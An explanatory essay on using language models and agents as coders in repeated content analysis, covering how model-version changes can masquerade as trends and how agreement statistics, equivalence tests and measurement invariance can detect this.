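# Can language model agents serve as stable coders in longitudinal measurement?

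## What does it mean for a coder to be stable over time?

Content analysis turns texts into data. A researcher writes a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for deciding what counts as an instance of some feature. One or more readers, called coders, apply the codebook to every text in a collection, and the researcher analyses the labels or scores they assign, called codes. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five trained coders read 40 newspaper articles about an election and recorded whether the tone of each made the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3).

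Many projects repeat their coding at intervals. Suppose researchers want to know whether news coverage has become more distrustful of the national government. Their codebook has a single yes/no category, "expresses distrust of the government". Under its rules for difficult cases, an article that only quotes a distrustful politician is coded no, and an editorial that takes the politician's side is coded yes. Every year the researchers draw 1,000 articles, code them and publish the share coded yes. Readers care mostly about how this share changes. If it was 20% last year and is 26% this year, they will want to know why distrust is spreading.

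Language models have made such series cheaper to produce. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) used a model to code headlines about that year's measles outbreak in Bangladesh, then tested whether the share of negative headlines changed from one phase of the outbreak to the next. At Pinterest, a model has labelled a fresh sample of content every day for over a year to estimate what fraction of views goes to material that breaks the company's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) reports that this is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review.

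### How a language model codes a text

The researcher sends the model a prompt containing the codebook and the text, and the model returns a label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models code texts from 14 published political science studies this way. Their prompt template had seven parts: a role for the model to adopt, the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

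A model writes its answer a small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. So if "yes" and "no" are about equally probable for an article, the same model with the same prompt can code it "yes" one day and "no" the next. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, therefore treat any single run as one draw from a distribution of possible results.

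For a study that lasts years, it also matters who holds the model. A company keeps a hosted model's parameters (the numbers set in training) on its machines, and researchers send it texts over the internet. Companies often offer dated snapshots, versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Imran and Zaman (2026), whose *OLAF* proposes treating the model as a measuring instrument, warn that updates can change a hosted model's behaviour under the same name and that version labels do not guarantee unchanged parameters. The company may also withdraw the model. Anyone with the hardware can store an open-weight model and run the same parameters a decade later, although its codes will still depend on the prompt and, at temperatures above zero, on chance. The coding protocol is everything that determines how the codes are produced (model version, prompt, sampling settings, tools, rules for combining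 several runs).

An agent coder works in several steps, with tools, memory or other models, whereas an ordinary model coder answers in one call. The similar term "coding agent" normally means an agent that writes software. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define one as a language model plus a generic harness, the surrounding program that lets it read files and run commands; Claude Code is an example. Such an agent can also sort texts: Ververs and colleagues used one to help them analyse free-text survey answers. They found only one earlier study in software engineering that had used a coding agent for qualitative analysis. Their project produced a codebook, but a yearly series needs a finished codebook that is applied unchanged each year.

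*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studies the safety frameworks in which AI developers state how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. An agentic system built on Anthropic's Claude received each pair of successive versions, along with the codebook and the developer's own account of the revision. For 710 commitments, it recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped the commitment, and whether a reader could have learned this from the developer's account. Other projects divide the work among several models. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) describes systems in which some models act as coders and others as reviewers or adjudicators, and they talk until they reach a consensus.

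### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that people conflate when they call coding reliable. Stability means that the same coder assigns the same codes when given the same texts again. Reproducibility, or "replicability", means that other coders, working independently from the same written instructions, assign the same codes. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard.

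Krippendorff ranks evidence of reproducibility above evidence of stability, and evidence of accuracy above both. But checking accuracy requires a trusted standard, which seldom exists. If one existed for a whole collection, nobody would need to code the collection, so researchers can usually check accuracy only on a small subsample. Some texts may have no right answer. Nakamura and colleagues argue that two careful people can read a passage differently without either making a mistake. Because accuracy is so hard to check, Krippendorff settles on measuring reproducibility, which content analysts report with statistics that correct the agreement between coders for chance.

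Under Krippendorff's definitions, two versions of a language model are two coders using the same codebook, even though people often call both "the model." The versions have different parameters and may err on different texts. A series that continues from one version to the next therefore depends on agreement between them, which Krippendorff calls reproducibility rather than stability. Rerunning the old version, even a hundred times, provides no evidence about that agreement.

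Krippendorff also insists that coders work independently, without discussing the task, because letting them settle doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement. A system in which several models confer and deliver one joint code therefore counts as one coder for the purposes of reproducibility. To test this, a researcher has to compare the system's codes with those of a separate coder.

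A coder can be perfectly stable and still wrong. A model that takes sarcastic headlines literally may misread the same headlines in the same way on every run. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that a stable measure can give consistent but biased results across runs. They also note that a human coder who returned to the same texts a year later would probably label some of them differently.

Zhu's project shows how hard it is in practice to tell which coder is wrong. Three fresh runs of the same model coded whether a developer had announced a change. They agreed with one another at 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed with the codes Zhu had settled on after checking the first pass at only 0.69 to 0.71, because they used the label "partially announced" far more freely. This pattern looks like a stable coder with a bias. Zhu then went back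 over the disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model recode them blind, and changed 125 of the announcement codes, 84 of them from "silent" to "partially announced". Agreement with the runs rose to about 0.85. It is uncertain whether moving towards the model's codes made Zhu's more accurate, since no other human coded the texts.

### When the coder changes between two dates

For a series, the danger is a change in the coder that looks like a change in the world. The problem is much older than language models. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, listed nine rival explanations that an evaluator has to rule out before crediting a reform with an observed change, and called one of them "instrumentation": the instrument, the observers or the scoring changed, and the measurements changed with them. Leaving sampling chance aside,

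observed change = real change + change due to the coder.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring test of school students, ran into this problem in 1986, when the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have dropped sharply in two years. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that a new analysis found the most likely cause was a change in the test's design, which put questions from 1984 into a different context. The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick (1992) is a little more cautious and attributes the apparent drop partly to the changes in the assessment.

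Sensitivity and specificity are enough to show how the same thing happens to the news series. Sensitivity is the share of true yes cases that a coder codes as yes, and specificity is the share of true no cases that it codes as no. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Suppose that 20% of the articles are truly distrustful in both years, or 200 of each year's 1,000. In the first year, the researchers use a coder with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95. For the second year, they replace it with one that has 0.90 on both.

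| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| True cases coded yes (of 200) | 160 | 180 |
| Other articles coded yes (of 800) | 40 | 80 |
| Reported share | 20% | 26% |
| Articles coded correctly | 92% | 90% |

The published series rises from 20% to 26%, although nothing has happened in the news. In every 1,000 articles, the new coder finds 20 more of the real cases than the old one did, but it also wrongly counts 40 more articles as cases. The old coder codes 92% of articles correctly and the new one 90%, so a validation that looked only at that figure would probably have passed both. The old coder's 20% was right only because its 40 misses happened to balance its 40 false alarms.

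Significance tests do not protect against a change in the coder. With 1,000 articles a year, sampling chance would produce a six-point gap only about once in 700 tries, so a gap of that size caused by the coder would be statistically significant, and a larger sample would make it look more certain. Campbell (1969) listed nine threats to validity and noted that significance tests address only one of them, the random instability of measures.

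*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general relation. That paper concerns models that grade answers, but the algebra holds for any yes/no coder and carries over to sorting texts unchanged:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

If the coder and its error rates stay the same, it understates real changes. The old coder would report a rise from 20% to 30% as a rise from 20% to 27.5%, because the change it reports is only 0.75 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) times the true change. Apart from sampling noise, it cannot report a change where there was none. Swapping coders can also hide a real change. If true distrust had fallen from 20% to 12.5% in the year of the swap, the new coder would have reported exactly 20%, and the series would have shown no change.

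Rare categories are affected most. With a true share of 1%, the old coder would report 5.75% and the new one 10.8%, almost twice as much. Dobi and colleagues face an extreme case of this at Pinterest. When one view in a thousand goes to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the model's flags false alarms. They therefore watch that rate at least as closely as the sensitivity, so that labelling error cannot "masquerade as a real trend".

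A researcher who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the new coder it gives (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 20%, which is the true share. But the error rates must be those of the coder that produced the codes. Using the old coder's rates to correct the new coder's 26% gives 28%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

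The rates are also hard to estimate precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a yes/no task, deciding whether paired items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model found 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and rejected 91 of 94 others (specificity 0.968). These results are weak evidence of how well the model would code distrust in news articles, but they show the effect of sample size. With 70 positive cases, the sensitivity is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is close to the ten-point gap between the old and new coders in the example.

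### What can change

Five things can move the codes between one date and the next.

- The run: the same model with the same prompt may code a borderline text differently the second time.
- The prompt: a small rewording, such as "defect repair" for "bug fix" in Imran and Zaman's example, can alter the output.
- The agent's set-up: tools, memory, the division of work among models and the rule for combining their answers can all differ.
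- The model version: the provider updates or withdraws the model, or the researchers move to a better one.
- The texts: the material may come to differ in style, source or completeness, and the coder's error rates with it.

The model version can change during an ordinary project. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) reports such a switch between two phases of its analysis, and argues that it did little harm because the model only proposed labels and people decided on every one. It adds that studies whose findings are the model's output lack this protection. A study that reports yearly shares coded by a model alone is in that position.

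Even a completely frozen coder can become unstable when the texts change. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran AI-text detectors over more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and found that the share of fully machine-written pieces at local news agencies had grown about tenfold since the period before ChatGPT. If a coder is better or worse at spotting distrust in machine-written prose than in human-written prose, its overall sensitivity shifts as that share grows, even if the model and prompt stay the same. The sample can also shrink. In the measles study, the number of headlines fell from 172 in May to 32 in June, partly because attention had faded and partly because the web archive that supplied them had not yet captured all the recent pages.

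## How is agreement between coders calculated, and what does it miss?

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of texts to which two coders give the same code. If the researchers in the distrust example knew the true code of every article, they could calculate each coder's percent agreement with the true codes in the same way. It would be 92% for the old coder and 90% for the new one.

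These figures are hard to interpret because coders agree on some texts by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) discusses a case in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of utterances (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), slightly more than two coders who read every utterance and agreed on 90%.

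### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To calculate chance agreement, the researcher multiplies the two coders' shares of texts in each category and adds the products. In the distrust example, 20% of articles are truly yes and the old coder also codes 20% yes, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68. For the new coder, which codes 26% yes, it is 0.644.

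| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement with the truth | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.644 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reported share | 20% | 26% |

The old and new coders have similar kappas, 0.75 and 0.72, but the shares they report differ by six points. A researcher who validated each coder in its own year would probably conclude from the kappas that the quality of the coding had hardly changed. Kappa weights missed cases and false alarms equally, but each miss lowers the reported share and each false alarm raises it. The old coder's misses and false alarms cancel out, while most of the new coder's errors are false alarms.

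### Ordered codes and Krippendorff's alpha

On a scale from 1 to 5, confusing 1 with 5 is worse than confusing 4 with 5. Quadratically weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the distance between the two codes:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

A three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. Chance is again defined by assuming that each coder keeps its own distribution of codes but assigns them without regard to the texts.

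Krippendorff's alpha also works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Unlike kappa, Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled codes of all coders. It works with any number of coders, missing codes, and different measurement scales. For unordered categories, it scores each pair of codes as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it squares the difference between them.

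Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, each code ten items as 0 or 1. The table shows how many items received each pair of codes.

| | Owen: 0 | Owen: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg: 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Meg: 1 | 1 | 1 |

1. They disagree on 3 + 1 = 4 of the ten items, so observed disagreement is 4/10 = 0.4.
2. Together they assigned 20 codes, of which 14 were 0 and 6 were 1.
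3. If someone drew two of those 20 codes at random, the probability that they differed would be 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095.

Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, which is hardly better than chance.

The choice of scale can change alpha substantially. When Hayes and Krippendorff had five coders rate how competitive election coverage made a challenger look, alpha was 0.76 with the four possible ratings treated as ordered and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated categories, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart.

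### Where do 0.80 and 0.667 come from?

Researchers commonly treat an alpha or kappa of 0.80 as good and a value between 0.667 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace the rule to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996. Krippendorff later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch (1977), which labels anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". On either scale, the old and new coders in the distrust example would get the same rating.

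The original argument for 0.80 concerned correlations, not trends. According to *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80, and he added the condition that the disagreement must be random noise. Reidsma and Carletta examined that condition by corrupting the labels of artificial data, training a classifier on them and testing it against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the errors were random, the classifier still learned the real pattern. When the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned the overuse too, and its test scores were misleadingly high. With a weak underlying pattern, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.80. Their subject was machine learning, but a category's yearly share is at least as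 exposed to overuse of that category, because errors in one direction do not cancel out.

A fixed threshold can also be higher than the agreement people achieve. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) coded how research papers describe their human annotators. Agreement between the human coders was 0.585, and the best model reached 0.606 against the final human codes, both below 0.667. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to set a target in advance, based on what the codes are for. A target for kappa alone is not enough if the purpose is to detect a change of a few percentage points in a share.

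### Why do rare categories score so low?

Suppose that the old coder keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and its specificity of 0.95 while the true share of distrustful articles changes.

| True share | Articles coded correctly | Kappa against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.22 |

As the category becomes rarer, the coder gets more articles right, since most are easy to code as no, but kappa and alpha fall sharply. Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified, because a coder who hardly distinguishes between the categories can also reach high agreement when one of them is very common. They show that, with a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one coder's yes codes that the other coder also codes as yes.

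A fall in kappa from one year to the next does not prove that the coder has drifted, because kappa also depends on how common the category is. If distrust really fell from 20% to 10%, an unchanged coder's kappa would fall from 0.75 to 0.68. For the same reason, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, warn against general cut-offs and against comparing values across studies. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each year avoids this problem.

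### Direction and size

A coder's severity is its tendency to score lower than a reference coder, or to apply a category more or less readily. Correlation does not detect differences in severity. If one coder scores four articles 1, 2, 3 and 4 for distrust and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is 1, even though the second coder's average is one point higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that 12 models grading school essays all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

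Weighted kappa and alpha do reflect the difference, and both are 0.71 for the four articles. But they would also be 0.71 if the second coder had scored every article a point lower than the first, and many patterns of scattered disagreement would produce a similar value. Neither coefficient therefore shows which way the scores moved or how far.

Fang and colleagues had a model and human experts score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, in only ten conversations. The model differed from the experts seven times, and each time its score was exactly one point too high. This pattern suggests that the model was not simply guessing, although alpha was only 0.222. The correlation for the same pairs of scores was fairly high, at 0.69. The model's explanation for one of the scores showed that it was also rewarding goals for being measurable, which the codebook did not ask for. After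 the researchers revised the prompt, alpha rose to 0.894.

So a researcher should report the difference in average score, or in the share coded yes, next to the agreement statistic.

### Agreement within each period and between versions

Validating each coder against human codes does not establish how well the two coders agree with each other. For that, both have to code the same texts. If the old and new coders made their errors independently of each other, their codes for one year's 1,000 articles would look like this:

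| | New coder: yes | New coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| Old coder: yes | 148 | 52 |
| Old coder: no | 112 | 688 |

The two coders agree on 83.6% of articles, but kappa is only 0.54, well below their kappas of 0.75 and 0.72 against the truth. The counts in the two cells where they disagree matter most for the series. The new coder adds 112 yes codes and removes 52, a net gain of 60 articles, or six points. If the same 164 disagreements had split evenly, 82 each way, the two coders would have reported identical shares of yes codes. Alpha would still have been 0.54, and kappa would have been very slightly lower. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because systematic disagreement can inflate it, and they recommend alpha instead. Artstein and Poesio agree that alpha suits questions of reliability better, but find that the choice seldom changes the value much.

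One agreement figure for a whole series can hide a change of coder almost completely. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had a model code the same texts 30 times and calculated alpha both over all runs so far and between each run and the one before it. If the first 29 runs came from the old coder and were identical, and the provider then switched to the new one, the alpha over all 30 runs would be 0.97, because only 29 of the 435 pairs of runs include the last run. The alpha for the last two runs alone would be 0.54. Comparing neighbouring runs catches an abrupt switch, but it can miss slow drift, in which each run closely resembles the one before but the latest is far from the first. The latest codes should therefore also be compared with the earliest.

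Pooling years also causes problems when validating against human codes. The pooled kappa for the two years of the distrust series is 0.73, which shows no sign of a break between them. Pooling can even make coders appear to agree more than chance would predict when they don't. If two coders assigned yes at random to 10% of articles in one year and 50% in the next, kappa would be zero in each year but 0.19 over both, because both coders said yes more often in the second year. Fang and colleagues recommend drawing a separate human-coded sample from each period that the study will compare.

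### Uncertainty and equivalence

Agreement is estimated from a sample of texts, so it should be reported with a confidence interval, usually calculated by bootstrapping. From 200 double-coded texts, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some texts appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates alpha. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 200 human-coded articles, the old coder's kappa of 0.75 would have an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.87, which includes both customary thresholds.

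A confidence interval for agreement that is calculated by resampling depends on what is resampled. Hayes and Krippendorff's software resamples pairs of codes, and for the election coverage it gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. In simulations with 100 texts, Zapf and colleagues found that 95% intervals of this kind typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole texts, each with all its codes, brought that figure close to 95%. The election interval is therefore probably too narrow. Codes for the same text are not independent, so running a model 30 times on 100 articles does not produce 3,000 independent observations.

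Many researchers test whether agreement is better than chance, but coders who pass this test easily could still be useless for measuring a trend. An ordinary significance test also cannot show whether the old and new coders in a series are close enough to treat as the same. Suppose the researchers double-code 100 articles with the two coders in the example. A typical result would be a gap of six points with a 95% interval from about −2 to +14, which is "not significant" because the interval includes zero. A test on 100 articles would miss this real six-point gap about two times in three, and a test on fewer articles would miss it more often.

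An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the researcher must show that any difference between the coders is too small to matter. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the study, say two points. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the new coder reports at least two points more than the old one, and one to reject the possibility that it reports at least two points less. With each test at the 5% level, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. A small sample makes equivalence harder to show because it widens the interval.

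Showing that two model versions assign a label at nearly the same rate takes more double-coded texts than many validation sets contain. If the versions disagree on 5% of texts, evenly in both directions, the confidence interval for the difference in rates fits within a margin of two percentage points only with at least about 340 texts, even when the observed difference is zero. For an 80% chance of passing this test, the researcher needs about 1,070.

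The margin must also apply to the right quantity. Sunkavalli tested whether a model's agreement with human graders stayed within 0.02 on quadratically weighted kappa when its version changed. That is a reasonable test of whether grading quality held up, but it could not have shown that the scores stayed the same. In the distrust example, a coder that found 180 of the 200 true cases and wrongly counted 67 other articles would match the old coder's kappa of 0.75 but report a share of 24.7% instead of 20%.

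## What would show that codes mean the same thing at two dates?

An equivalence test can show that two coders report nearly the same share for one set of texts. A trend needs more than that. Texts that express the concept equally must have the same chance of each code, whatever the date or the version of the coder. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, quotes the formal definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Gideon Mellenbergh had stated much the same condition for test questions in 1989. For a coded series it becomes:

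P(code | concept, date) = P(code | concept).

The vertical bar means "given". If someone already knows how much distrust an article expresses, knowing the year of coding or the version of the coder must not help them predict the code. The level of distrust itself can still rise or fall.

For a yes/no code, invariance means that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate both stay constant. Changing the coder in the distrust example raises both rates, which breaks invariance for both distrustful and other articles.

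A replacement coder with the old coder's sensitivity and specificity would satisfy invariance even if it made its errors on different articles, because the yes codes it added would balance the ones it dropped. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats consistency across model updates as part of reliability, which researchers should establish before they examine validity. That order is sensible, but what matters for a trend is whether the errors depend on the date. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) points out that even labels that are 95% accurate can badly bias an estimate if the errors are related to the variable under study.

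Whether a coder is invariant also depends on how finely the researcher defines the concept. Suppose a frozen coder finds 95% of the openly distrustful articles and 50% of the subtle ones. If two thirds of the distrustful articles are open about it, the coder's sensitivity is 0.80. If only one third are open the next year, its sensitivity is 0.65, and the reported share falls from 20% to 17% although just as many articles are distrustful. The coder still treats each article as before, so it is invariant if distrust is defined as a matter of degree. If distrust is defined as a yes/no property, the coder is not invariant, because its sensitivity has changed. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) has a related problem with scores calculated from word meanings. Its method holds the scale fixed over time, but the paper acknowledges that this does not fully test invariance,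 which is hard to establish because language evolves.

### Intercepts, loadings and four levels of invariance

Psychologists developed most invariance tests for questionnaires, in which several questions measure one attitude. A codebook can take the same form. The researchers could replace their single yes/no category with four items, each scored from 0 to 10: whether the article accuses officials of lying, doubts official figures, portrays institutions as self-serving, and advises readers to ignore official advice. A factor model then describes each item's score as

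score = intercept + loading × concept + error.

The intercept is the average score of an article with no distrust. The loading is the number of points the score rises for each extra unit of distrust. Nobody observes distrust directly, so the model estimates it from how the four scores vary together.

| Level of invariance | What is equal at both dates | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
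| Configural | Which items reflect the concept | The general structure only |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the concept varies with other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average level of the concept |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread of the raw scores too |

A trend is a comparison of averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose the old and new coders differ only in the intercept of the item about lying, which is 1.0 for the old coder and 1.6 for the new one. The item's loading is 1.5 for both. Broadsheets and tabloids each supply half of the articles, and their distrust does not change between the two years.

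| | True distrust | Old coder's average score | New coder's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadsheets | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Tabloids | 3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| All articles | 2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Tabloids score three points above broadsheets with either coder, so a study of which newspapers are more distrustful gets the same answer in both years. But the series rises by 0.6 points, and anyone who mistakes that rise for a change in the news will conclude that distrust grew by 0.4 units (0.6 / 1.5).

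A change in the loading distorts comparisons within a year as well. If the new coder had kept the intercept of 1.0 but had a loading of 1.0, the gap between tabloids and broadsheets would have shrunk to two points. Sunkavalli found differences of this kind between models and people. On two of four sets of English essays, the scores of all 11 models rose less steeply with quality than those of the human graders did. The pattern was absent on one set and reversed on another. Subtracting a constant from a model's scores cannot repair a difference that depends on quality. The sizes of these effects belong to essay grading, but the problem also applies to categories, because the earlier equation for the reported share has the same form as a factor model:

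reported share = false-positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share.

The false-positive rate is the intercept and the term in brackets is the loading. Changing coders raised the intercept from 0.05 to 0.10 and the loading from 0.75 to 0.80. At a true share of 20%, the higher intercept accounts for five of the six spurious percentage points and the higher loading for one.

To test for invariance, researchers usually fit a series of models to the data from both dates and check whether the fit gets much worse as the models become stricter. The series described in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) starts with a model in which loadings and intercepts can differ between groups, then requires equal loadings, then equal intercepts too. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of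 Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) accepts metric invariance if the CFI changes by less than 0.02 and scalar invariance if it changes by less than 0.01, and sets similar limits for two other indices.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a test that fails at the scalar level, though it concerns simulated survey respondents rather than coders. In a comparison of simulated men and women, the CFI was 0.954 with no equality constraints, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. These results give good support for comparing relationships across the two groups but little for comparing their averages.

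These cut-offs are conventions for judging how well a model fits. A researcher cannot work out from a CFI change of 0.009 whether the spurious part of a trend is one point or five, so a study that passes the test still needs a margin in the units of the trend.

### Why does every test need something fixed?

Imagine that the researchers calculate the change in each item's average score between two years. Here are three different histories that could lie behind the numbers:

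| Item | Loading | Only the first item drifts | All four items drift | Distrust really rises by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses officials of lying | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Doubts official figures | 1.0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Portrays institutions as self-serving | 1.0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Advises readers to ignore official advice | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The last two columns are identical, so no statistical test on these scores can tell a drifting coder from a real change. The researchers have four changes in averages but five unknowns (four possible intercept shifts and one change in distrust), so they have to assume that at least one thing stayed the same. If all four loadings had been equal, a new version of the coder that scored every item a little higher would have produced this kind of pattern.

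When only some items drift, researchers can settle for partial invariance. They let the intercept of the item about lying differ between the dates and hold the other three equal. In the history where only that item drifts, the model then correctly estimates that distrust did not change, whereas a simple average of the four items would have risen by 0.15. This correction depends on the assumption that the other three items did not drift. The scores would be the same if distrust had risen by 0.4 and those three items had drifted downwards by just enough to hide it. That would be a strange coincidence, but researchers cannot rule it out from the scores without knowledge of the items.

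Researchers can hold something other than an item constant. If the old and new coders code the same texts, the distrust in those texts is the same for both, so any difference in average scores must come from the coders. Double coding and anchor sets rely on this. Researchers can also treat human codes as fixed, which assumes that the human coders have not drifted.

### What can play the part of the items?

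There are two ways to apply the factor model to language models. In one, the items are parts of the codebook and the groups are versions of the coder. This approach can show that a new version applies the code for accusations of lying more readily but codes the other items as before. If each version codes only its own year's articles, the approach cannot separate a general shift in leniency from a real trend, for the reason just given.

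In the other, the same texts go to several models, each model counts as an item, and the groups are dates. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, collected data of this shape for a single year. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, on 13 measures. For sentiment, the models had similar loadings on the main pattern their scores shared, between 0.36 and 0.39. For integrity, the loadings ran from 0.20 to 0.45. On political risk, the models from Anthropic and Alibaba scored more than 99% of calls at exactly zero, while the other five found some risk in 12% to 42% of them. For one call that discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 because of the tariffs, while Alibaba's model mentioned the same discussion and scored it 0.00. Not even configural invariance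 holds across the seven models for political risk.

If researchers repeated such an exercise every year, they could notice when one company's update moved its model away from the other six, but not when all seven moved together. The models might move together if journalists adopted a style that every model misreads, or if models trained on overlapping data acquired the same bias. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows that agreement and reliability statistics can miss a shared bias. Kishore simulated scores by three models, with four prompts each, for requests written by learners of English, and added a bonus for longer answers to the model scores but not to the simulated human ratings. The combined model score correlated with the human average at 0.88 and had almost exactly the same mean, and neither set of statistics revealed the bonus. It appeared only when Kishore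 regressed the difference between model and human scores on length. If the articles in a series grew longer each year, a bonus like this would raise their scores over time.

Prompts can also serve as items. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a model four versions of a grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their statistical model gives each prompt its own thresholds and its own equivalent of a loading, while every text has a single underlying quality. They studied the grading of summaries, dialogues and images, but the method would work just as well for ordered codes in a codebook. It can reveal unstable wording, but it detects model updates poorly because all four prompts go to the same model and an update can shift them all at once. Choi and colleagues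 also assume that quality averages about zero across the texts. This is harmless within one batch, but if the statistical model were fitted separately to each year, a real rise in distrust would look like a change in the coder's thresholds.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning when it breaks invariance, meaning that texts with the same level of the concept have different chances of getting a given code on that item, depending on the group. Educational testers check for this so that a question does not favour, for example, boys over girls of equal ability. In a coded series, the groups would be coder versions or dates.

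Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the standard Mantel-Haenszel procedure. The researcher sorts the cases into strata of equal ability, or here equal distrust, and counts the successes and failures of each group within every stratum. For two coders it gives

odds ratio = sum of (old yes × new no / N) ÷ sum of (old no × new yes / N),

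where N is the number of codes in a stratum and each sum runs over all strata. In the running example there are two strata, distrustful articles and all others:

(160 × 20 / 400 + 40 × 720 / 1,600) ÷ (40 × 180 / 400 + 760 × 80 / 1,600) = 26 / 56 = 0.46.

So for equally distrustful articles, the old coder's odds of answering yes are a little under half the new coder's. Without differential functioning, the odds would be equal.

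This calculation used the true codes, which researchers seldom have. Testers usually match people on their total score instead, which works if most items are sound. If every item drifts, this method matches articles that have the same total but are not equally distrustful. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs into the same problem with benchmark questions in several languages. A formal analysis would first have to equate the language groups on ability, which is not well defined when language itself affects how well a model performs.

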